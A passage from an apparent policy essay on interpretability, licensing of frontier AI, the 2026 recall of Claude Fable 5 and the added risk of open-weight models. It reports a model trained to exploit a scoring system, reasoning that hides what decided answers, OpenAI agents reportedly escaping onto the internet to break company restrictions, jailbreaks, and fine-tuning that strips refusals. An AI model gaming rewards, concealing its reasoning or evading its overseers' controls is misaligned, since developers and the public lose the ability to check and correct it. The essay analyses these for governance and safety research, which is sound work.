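internal numbers ≈ a₁ × feature 1 + a₂ × feature 2 + …, where almost every a is zero

People or AI systems then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and test the label by turning the feature up or down. When Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one version of its chatbot Claude, the chatbot kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The sum of the features is only approximate, and whatever it leaves out remains unexplained.

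A circuit is a group of features or other parts that work together to produce a behaviour. If someone asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". When Anthropic's researchers tested this by replacing Texas with California inside the network, the answer changed to Sacramento. This test is much stronger evidence of how the model reached its answer than a plausible explanation based only on the output.

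In 2025, Anthropic could explain only part of how its models worked. Dario Amodei, who runs the company, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that it had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model. He thought even a small model might have a billion or more, so the company had found perhaps 3% of them. In March 2025, its researchers said that tracing circuits gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they had captured only part of what the model did.

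*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, concludes that most detailed circuit studies still cover small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks. One of the best-understood tasks is completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit for this task detects the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other one. This is a real explanation, but it covers only one small skill out of the huge number a chatbot has.

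AI may speed up the work. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had AI agents explain 84 partly artificial circuits whose right answers were known. The agents proposed what each part did, tested the idea by intervening in the circuit, and revised it. They produced useful explanations, but none of the four language models behind them was consistently best. The agents started with circuits that someone had already located.

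One behaviour may also have more than one correct explanation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) cites several studies in which different circuits could account for the same behaviour. When the data fits in a spreadsheet, having many good models helps, because a lender can use any simple one. But a chatbot's auditor needs to know what that particular network does, and two careful auditors might submit different circuits that both pass the usual checks.

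### Amodei's 2027 goal

In the same essay, from April 2025, Amodei said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He bet that a tool he compared to an MRI scan would exist within five to ten years.

One way to measure progress is to plant a fault in a model and ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is. Anthropic did this in 2025 with a model it had trained to exploit flaws in an automatic scoring system. Three of four teams found the fault. The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the others had its weights and training data. Amodei reports that some successful teams made good use of interpretability tools, but because they could also search the training data, the exercise doesn't show how much those tools contributed.

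Finding one planted fault also doesn't show that auditors would catch most faults. If they found 20 out of 20 independent planted faults, an official could be 95% confident that they would find at least 86% of similar ones. To be equally confident that they would find at least 95%, the official would need them to find 59 out of 59. Faults that arise by accident in training might be harder to find than planted ones.

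In November 2026, researchers were still far from being able to show that a model is understood well enough. In a survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote that people do not know how neural networks work and do not reliably control them. They also thought it unclear whether current methods could deal with the serious failures that ordinary testing misses. One problem they list is that sparse autoencoders can produce different features when researchers retrain them from a different random starting point.

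Some interpretability researchers no longer see their field as a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Others still aim for complete understanding, which Barez and colleagues distinguish from a "pragmatic" approach that judges methods by how useful they are for particular safety tasks. The doubters have a strong argument when the aim is to prove a model safe, because failing to find a feature linked to deception proves little while most of the network remains unexplained. Finding such a feature is still a reason to investigate.

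### Can a chatbot explain itself?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model may have reached its answer in another way, even though the written reasoning is readable by anyone and looks like the explanation that regulators want.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer in test questions and examined the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the rest, the reasoning left out something that had decided the answer. These results may not hold for later models.

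Explanations that a model gives afterwards have the same problem. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that one part of the network estimated the sum while another computed the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done this, its answer described the school method of carrying the one.

Written reasoning is better evidence when a task is too hard to do without it, because the answer then depends on the written steps. Testers can check this by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. The text also helps catch misconduct, since a written plan to cheat gives the developer good reason to stop the model. Harmless reasoning is weaker evidence of good conduct, and it can't replace the true reasons that a lender owes a refused borrower.

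### What could a regulator measure today?

For models that use spreadsheet data, an official could invite anyone to submit an interpretable model and compare the best one with the seller's network. Rudin's proposal doesn't define "equally accurate", but Bin Tareaf and colleagues show how to do so. Before comparing their models, they decided that a difference of up to 0.005 in AUC wouldn't count. On the raw scores in the table, that margin would rule out a network for credit-card default, where the EBM is 0.004 behind, and allow one for airline satisfaction, where the EBM is 0.010 behind. The choice of margin is political as well as technical, since a margin of 0.003 would allow both networks.

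The official would still have to decide which entries count as interpretable. Billa and colleagues used stand-ins for interpretability, such as the size of a decision tree, and said nobody can objectively compare it across different types of model. A regulator could set a size limit for each type. It could also ask loan officers to predict a model's decisions on new files, a far easier version of the forecasts Turner wanted from developers of language models.

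None of this shows the official whether the model is good enough to use. Testing its behaviour is a better way to find out, and it works equally well on opaque models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied their ten models, unchanged, to 430,755 people surveyed a year later, and all ten were almost as accurate as before. By counting results, they also found that the EBM identified 75% of past heart attacks among women but 89% among men. An opaque model had nearly the same gap. The EBM's curves helped show how sex affected the score, but setting separate thresholds for men and women largely closed the gap in both models.

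Behavioural tests can also give an official an upper limit on a model's error rate. If a model makes no serious error in 3,000 independent, realistic cases, the official can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000. That may be enough to approve a hospital tool with a narrow job, but a chatbot that has a million conversations a day could still make up to 1,000 serious errors daily. The calculation holds only if the model behaves the same way in use as it does in tests. People who worry about deceptive models doubt that it will, and Amodei compares relying on behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists.

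Amodei nevertheless opposed requiring companies to run interpretability tests, because it wasn't clear what a law should ask them to do. He preferred requiring them to disclose how they use interpretability in their safety testing. He runs a company that such a law would cover, but he is right that no official could yet say what result should count as a pass. Officials could, however, have outsiders plant faults in a copy of a model, let the developer's auditors look for them using any methods they choose, and publish how many the auditors find. For now, officials would still have to base approval of a chatbot mainly on behavioural tests, but the auditors' results would help them judge how much those tests might be missing.

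## Should the most capable models need a government licence?

Behavioural tests can miss dangers, and no developer can yet show that it understands a large model well enough to make up for this. Some people therefore want developers to need a government licence to release the most capable models. Whether a model needed a licence would depend on what it can do. A weak model would not need one, however opaque it was, and a government could refuse one for a powerful model even if its developer understood it perfectly. Opacity is still one of the main reasons for the proposal, because developers often learn what a new model can do only after training it.

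### From threshold to revocation

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggested licences for releasing frontier models and perhaps for developing them. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed scheme for US lawmakers. A licensing system that combined the two could work like this:

1. A company needs a licence if training its model takes more than 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic). Anthropic would cover only companies that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.
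2. The company tests whether the model could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, whether it could escape control, and whether it could speed up these dangers by automating research. An independent evaluator with access to the model and the unredacted reports gives a second opinion.
3. The regulator grants the licence if the company has met the safety standards.
4. A company that disagrees with the decision can ask a court for a fast review.
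5. If new evidence appears, such as a way around the safeguards, the company repeats the assessment. The regulator can then restrict the model or revoke the licence.

Anthropic's own scheme is weaker than a licence, because a company could release a model unless the regulator stepped in. If the regulator acted too slowly, the release would go ahead, whereas a licence would hold it until the regulator approved. The regulator could step in only if reports were missing, the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. In one version, it could not act on its own view of the risk. That protects companies from arbitrary decisions by officials, but the regulator could do nothing about a danger that only it had noticed.

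Anderljung and colleagues would consider licensing development as well because, before a model's release, thieves can steal it and the company may already be using it internally. A development licence could require good security and a risk assessment before training starts. Similarly, experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate even for test flights.

### The case for deciding before release

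A court can order compensation for a wrongly refused loan, but no company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic. Anderljung and colleagues add that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that safeguards are hard to make reliable, and that models spread quickly. But they thought licensing might be too burdensome for the risks posed by the models of 2023.

Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that it was time for binding rules. In 2023 and 2024 he had worried that early laws would miss the real risks, so his company, Anthropic, supported disclosure laws instead. He changed his position after Claude Mythos Preview. According to an Anthropic summary with the same title, this model found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei wants frontier models to be tested as aircraft are, and he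 wants the government to be able to block or reverse their release. He would limit this power to the four risks in Anthropic's scheme and add protections against political favouritism.

A developer could pass these tests without explaining anything about its model, which fits Amodei's earlier opposition to compulsory interpretability tests. Licensing can't make the tests more reliable, but it gives the final decision to someone other than the company. The company may have spent a lot of money on the model and has an incentive to interpret doubtful results favourably.

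### Concentrated power and captured regulators

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) is the best-known reply to Anderljung and colleagues. Jeremy Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can guarantee that a computer is. He concludes that regulators who insisted on safety would let the public use only a restricted service, while a few companies kept the full model. Staff at those companies could study the model, fine-tune it and use it to build the next one. Howard warns that if AI became extremely powerful, the companies might become more powerful than governments, and people who wanted that power would steal the weights or seek jobs on the licensing board.

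He is right that a licence for the public version does little about the version inside the company. Anthropic's scheme would require developers to report on riskier models that they use internally, but a report doesn't give anyone else access. Companies already keep their best models closed for commercial reasons, though, so the gap in access would exist without licensing. Licensing could make it permanent by making it illegal for others to catch up without permission.

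Howard would regulate uses instead, especially in fields such as medicine, and require extra checks before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. He says developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That argument looks weaker since July 2026, when the public learned that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found their own way onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A rule that applied only to customers would not have covered agents inside OpenAI.

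Regulatory capture is a more ordinary danger. A regulator that relies on the industry for its expertise may end up serving it, and established companies can afford compliance costs that would put a newcomer out of business. Howard pointed out that many of the people behind the 2023 proposal had ties to OpenAI or Google. Anderljung and colleagues accept that licensing could strengthen incumbents. They suggest subsidising smaller developers, using independent experts, and making former regulators wait before they can work for the companies they regulated.

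Anthropic's revenue and spending test would help newcomers more directly by exempting them, but it would also exempt a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model. Lawmakers can reduce this gap by lowering the limits, but that would burden more of the companies Howard wants to protect.

### Thresholds that go out of date

A company can estimate a model's training compute in advance, while its abilities become clear only later. This makes compute a convenient trigger for a licence, but developers need less of it each year to get the same result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how fast this happens with a simple formula:

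capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Comparing models that share a training recipe but use different amounts of compute gives k. The rise in b over time then measures how much the recipes have improved. Suppose that ten times more compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and better recipes add 5 points a year. After a year, a developer needs about a third of the compute to reach the same score, because 10^(5/10) is about 3.2.

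Estimates of the real rate range from 3 to 60 times less compute a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). At the slower rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need 10²⁴ in about 25 months. At the faster rate, that drop would take less than seven months, which is less time than most legislatures need to amend a law.

Developers can also improve a model after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that all the compute thresholds it examined count the computing used for training but not for inference, when the model answers. A developer could stay under the limit and then let the model work much longer on each problem. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so it adds little to the count.

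Anthropic proposes reviewing the criteria every year and perhaps switching to a threshold based on capability. A capability threshold stays relevant for longer, but a company must test a model before it knows whether the law applies. If the compute needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling, a single consumer graphics card may eventually be enough, and no licensing office could keep track of training on that scale.

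Licensing can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability but probably can't prevent it, and the delay may be short. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. A licence that held back only closed models would give defenders little more time than that to repair their software.

### An executive order without a licence

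A US executive order in June 2026 set a capability threshold for government review of AI models, but made the review voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that President Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May, with a review period of up to 90 days, but postponed it over concerns about American competitiveness. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, got the period cut to 30 days and resisted officials who wanted to make the review compulsory. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that Sacks and another official also pushed for a clause against licensing.

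Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

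Under this arrangement, a developer could decline the review or release a model that had done badly in it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers stayed out, if the definition was too narrow, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. Agencies had until 1 August to work out the threshold and the procedure. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials previewed the framework to companies on 4 August and that it exempted open-weight models for the time being. By then the government had forced a company to withdraw a frontier model.

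### The recall of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent a letter ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either version. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone.

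The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's side, as given by Sacks. He said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. He also said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

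Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

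Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers. It also disclosed that Fable had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. The company found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

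If those tests are right, the jailbreak as demonstrated added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. The tests don't show whether the same method could have unlocked something worse, which was presumably the government's fear. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the government published no evidence to support its position. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

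The legal basis was weak too. The letter said Anthropic now needed a licence under export law, citing a rule on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter nevertheless applied to foreigners from every country and didn't name any military use. US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. But someone who chats with Fable never receives its weights or code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein thought some dangerous answers might count as controlled technology, but the letter covered the models themselves. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the letter in court on 23 June.

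Ten days after the president disclaimed licensing, his administration had imposed it on one company. Section 3(c) did not prevent any of this, because it says only that the order's section on frontier models doesn't authorise licensing, and it leaves powers under other laws untouched.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both versions. Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Commerce Secretary Howard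 Lutnick cited an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. His wording leaves open whether the original order was justified.

Anthropic had supported a government power to block releases, but objected to how the government had used it. Its own proposal differs from the June recall at almost every step:

| Step | Anthropic's proposal | The June recall |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Training compute, plus revenue or spending | None published |
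| Evidence | Reports and an independent evaluation | A partner's report of a jailbreak |
| Grounds | A published list of violations | Unspecified national security concerns |
| Challenge | Fast review by a court | No fast review; an outside company sued |
| Return | When the company corrects the violation | No published conditions |

Without a published standard, a company can't tell in advance whether it is complying, and the public can't tell whether officials are treating companies equally. This was a serious problem because the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. It may have acted entirely out of concern for security, but nobody outside the government could check.

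A standard would have to define how serious a jailbreak must be to count as a failure, since Anthropic doubts that any developer can prevent them all. The company has proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. On the company's evidence, the Fable jailbreak would score very low on the first measure. A regulator would need to repeat the company's tests before relying on the results.

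The government's one good argument was that it needed to act quickly. If the jailbreak really had unlocked a cyber weapon, waiting months for a court could have been disastrous. But a law can let officials order an immediate suspension that lapses unless a court confirms it, as Anthropic's scheme does.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than licensing. Their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, announced on 3 September 2026, would permanently ban two kinds of system. The first matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. Sanders justified the bill partly by saying that AI companies' leaders admit they don't fully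 understand the technology.

The bill would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would watch for dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and supervise their removal. It would also oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban or the pause could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution.

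The first definition is the weakest part of the bill because current models already outperform most people on many tests, so a prosecutor could argue that ordinary chatbots are illegal. The magazine Reason made this criticism in November 2026 in "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...". A clearer bill would name the tests and the scores that count. The second definition is closer to what the sponsors fear, but it would be extremely difficult to prove that a system could disempower humanity without allowing a real attempt.

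The pause has no fixed end, so a government that disliked AI could prolong it by leaving the agency unfinished, and one that favoured the industry could end it quickly with weak rules. The bill also can't bind foreign developers, though it would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls.

The bill was introduced in September and has not become law. Reason reported in November that Casar was now describing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress. Sanders has kept to the broader plan. He again urged a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December, according to Newsweek's "Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban".

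### China's filings and American disclosure laws

China has come closer than the United States to a standing licence. Since August 2023, its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have required companies to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if they offer the public generative AI that could influence public opinion. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which sets criteria for rating how well governments control AI, puts approval, licensing and filing under a single indicator. That grouping makes sense for China, where filing works much like a licence because the authorities must accept a company's filing before it launches.

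The requirement depends on influence over the public, so a fairly weak chatbot needs a filing while a far more powerful model that a company uses only for its own research does not. The tests also focus on what the model says. A 2024 technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. In a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. China gives companies a published pass mark, which Anthropic lacked in June, but it also makes political censorship a condition of entering the market.

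California and New York require disclosure but let developers decide whether to release a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Anthropic says responsible companies already did this voluntarily, and that the law stops them from quietly abandoning the practice when competition increases. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic warned that the compute threshold might miss some powerful models. The company's 2026 proposal uses a threshold ten times lower.

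New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California's deadline depends on how serious the incident is, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Only California's law protects whistleblowers. Both laws apply only to developers, not to the companies that rent out computing power.

A Chinese regulator can keep a chatbot off the market because of its answers. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, but the developer decides how much risk that framework allows. A company there could report a serious danger, explain why it considers the danger acceptable, and release the model anyway.

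## How much danger does publishing a model's weights add?

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026 because the model ran only on servers the company controlled. If people had downloaded the weights, they could have kept using the model.

### What a developer gives up

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) traces the risks and benefits of publishing a model's weights to the same changes. The developer can no longer monitor, restrict or withdraw the model, but a hospital can run its own copy without sending patient records to anyone.

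Some oversight can survive the release of a model's weights, because companies that host open-weight models for customers know which models they are running, and a developer can ask them to watch for misuse. Many users need such a host because the largest models require expensive hardware. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested setup uses at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. A government or a well-funded criminal group could still run a private copy, though a lone criminal with a laptop could not. The protection is also temporary. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

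Publishing a model's weights makes its safeguards easier to remove. Britain's AI Security Institute notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. Filters and monitoring run outside the model, so a person with a private copy can leave them out.

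Removing a model's refusals by fine-tuning costs much less than building the model. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models took about $6 million of rented computing. Fine-tuning them would take less than 1% of that computing, and so cost less than $60,000. Most people who want an unrestricted model needn't pay even that, because they can download "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models that others have already published.

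### Counting only the added danger

A model that explains how to pick a lock adds little danger if the same instructions are in every library. Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose six steps for estimating a release's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond what people could already do. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that is good at finding flaws in small companies' networks. The numbers in this example are invented.

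1. Identify the threat. Criminals with little technical skill could use the model to break into small companies and demand a ransom.
2. Estimate the existing risk. Criminals already make 10,000 attempts a year without the model.
3. Examine existing defences. Software updates and filters stop 98% of these attempts, so there are 200 break-ins.
4. Estimate the added risk. With the model, criminals would make 12,000 attempts and succeed in 3% of them. That would mean 360 break-ins, or 160 more than before.
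5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves. If software makers used the model to find and fix flaws, the success rate might fall to 2.5%. There would then be 300 break-ins, or 100 more than before.
6. State the uncertainty. If criminals made 20,000 attempts instead of 12,000, there would be 500 break-ins, or 300 more than before.

Someone who counted every break-in that involved the model might blame it for all 300 in the fifth step, although 200 would have happened anyway. The result also depends heavily on what the release is compared with. If a rival has already published an equally good model, criminals can use that one, and the new release may add almost no danger. If the alternative is to offer the model only through an API, the developer has to estimate how well its monitoring would work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that it would work well.

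"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assesses how much risk open-weight models add for two kinds of misuse. For finding software flaws, it rates the added risk as low in early 2024, because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open-weight ones. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, it rates the added risk as considerable. The paper also examines seven earlier studies of misuse and finds that six left out part of the analysis. The omissions didn't make those studies wrong, but on their own the studies couldn't show that open-weight models had increased the danger.

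*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. It adds that a comparison on the day of release can't determine how much harm will follow, because others may later fine-tune the model.

### Small additions accumulate

Suppose there are 200 break-ins a year, and ten developers publish models one after another, each raising the yearly number by 5%. The first model adds 10 break-ins and the last adds about 16. Every developer can truthfully say that its own release made little difference, but together the releases have raised the total to about 326.

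This is a serious objection to judging each release against the latest rival. The comparison still makes sense for a single developer, because holding back its model would achieve little while an equally dangerous one was available. But a government has to consider the whole series of releases. It could compare every model with what was available on the same fixed date, or limit the total danger it will accept.

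A record of harmless releases is also weak evidence about the next model, because the earlier models may not have been good enough to cause much harm. The evidence on hacking shows how quickly such a record can go out of date.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of more than $1 million. This attacker could train a finished model further but couldn't build one like gpt-oss from scratch.

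The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, with no loss of general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. They compared these versions with three open-weight Chinese models and OpenAI's closed model o3.

In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It generally beat the open-weight models. On tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

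The version trained for hacking scored below o3 on every test. In simulated networks, neither model completed an attack without hints. The extra training hardly helped, because the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising ideas.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the altered versions stayed below its "High" level of danger, and OpenAI then published the original models' weights. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

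This was a much better test than checking whether the released version refuses harmful requests, since an attacker wouldn't use that version. OpenAI didn't give the rival open-weight models the same treatment, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them and overestimated the added risk. The comparison with o3 assumes that attackers could get a closed model's full ability by tricking it. If they couldn't, the comparison underestimates how much publishing gpt-oss helped them.

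Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single release being a big jump. They also thought that even small open-weight models might reach the "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Hacking tests of Chinese models in 2026

Within a year, open-weight models could do some of what gpt-oss had failed to do. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. One test used 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The models had to build exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, and got partial credit for each stage they reached. The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

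| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for building exploits | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that gave the model full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The results for GLM-5.2 (made by the Chinese company Z.ai) and the US models come from the joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), and from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The testers had switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3 was far behind on average, but it completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The simulated network had no defenders and didn't penalise actions that would set off an alarm, so the result shows more of a threat to small, badly protected companies than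 to a bank.

Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic later tested the model on the same Chrome flaws. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers also weakened the model's refusals while preserving most of its normal abilities.

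Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in making open-weight ones look dangerous. Its test also counted successes differently from the governments' test, so the numbers aren't comparable. But others agree that GLM-5.3 was a step forward. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar test.

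The low price of open-weight models adds to the danger. According to AISI, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 at list prices with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker using a cheaper model can afford many more attempts. The extra attempts help most when the attacker is searching a copy of some software for flaws, because nobody notices the failures. Hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably alert its owner.

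These are all tests, so they don't show how many crimes people have committed with the models. But they undermine the low rating Kapoor and colleagues gave in 2024, which depended partly on the lack of evidence that open-weight models were useful to attackers.

### Biology

The 2026 evidence on biological weapons is thinner. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American centre CAISI asked the model sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them than US models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

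An open-weight model's refusals matter less than how much useful biology it can provide, because someone who wants the answers can remove the refusals, as OpenAI did. In July 2025, OpenAI treated one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. If open-weight models lag closed ones by less than a year in biology, as they do in other fields, some may have reached that level by the summer of 2026, but none of these evaluations tested whether they had.

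Knowledge may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack. An attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, and a high score on written questions doesn't show that a model can supply the skill. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which using a language model didn't significantly improve people's access to the necessary information, compared with using the internet, but those studies used much weaker models.

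### Sexual images of real people

The clearest documented harm comes from fairly small image generators. People had long used Photoshop to make fake sexual images, and by 2020 a Telegram bot had used older AI techniques to produce more than 100,000 such images of women. Open-weight models made the abuse easier and more personal, because someone can fine-tune a model on pictures of a particular person and share it, and others can then make sexual images of that person without expertise. Kapoor and colleagues cite several real cases with identifiable victims. They also warn that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse could overwhelm the police.

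Many of these generators run on a phone or an ordinary laptop. A licensing law that applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would probably miss them, and it is too late to withdraw the ones already in circulation. Governments and websites can still act against models altered to produce these images, and against the images themselves. One non-profit coordinates the removal of known images across several platforms, but people can still share them through encrypted or anonymous services.

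A model far behind the best ones can therefore still do serious harm. For hacking and biology, though, the danger depends much more on how close open-weight models are to the best closed ones.

### How many months behind?

Researchers usually measure this gap in time, by finding the first closed model that scored as well as a given open-weight model. For example, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on the British institute's short hacking tasks, which puts it four months behind.

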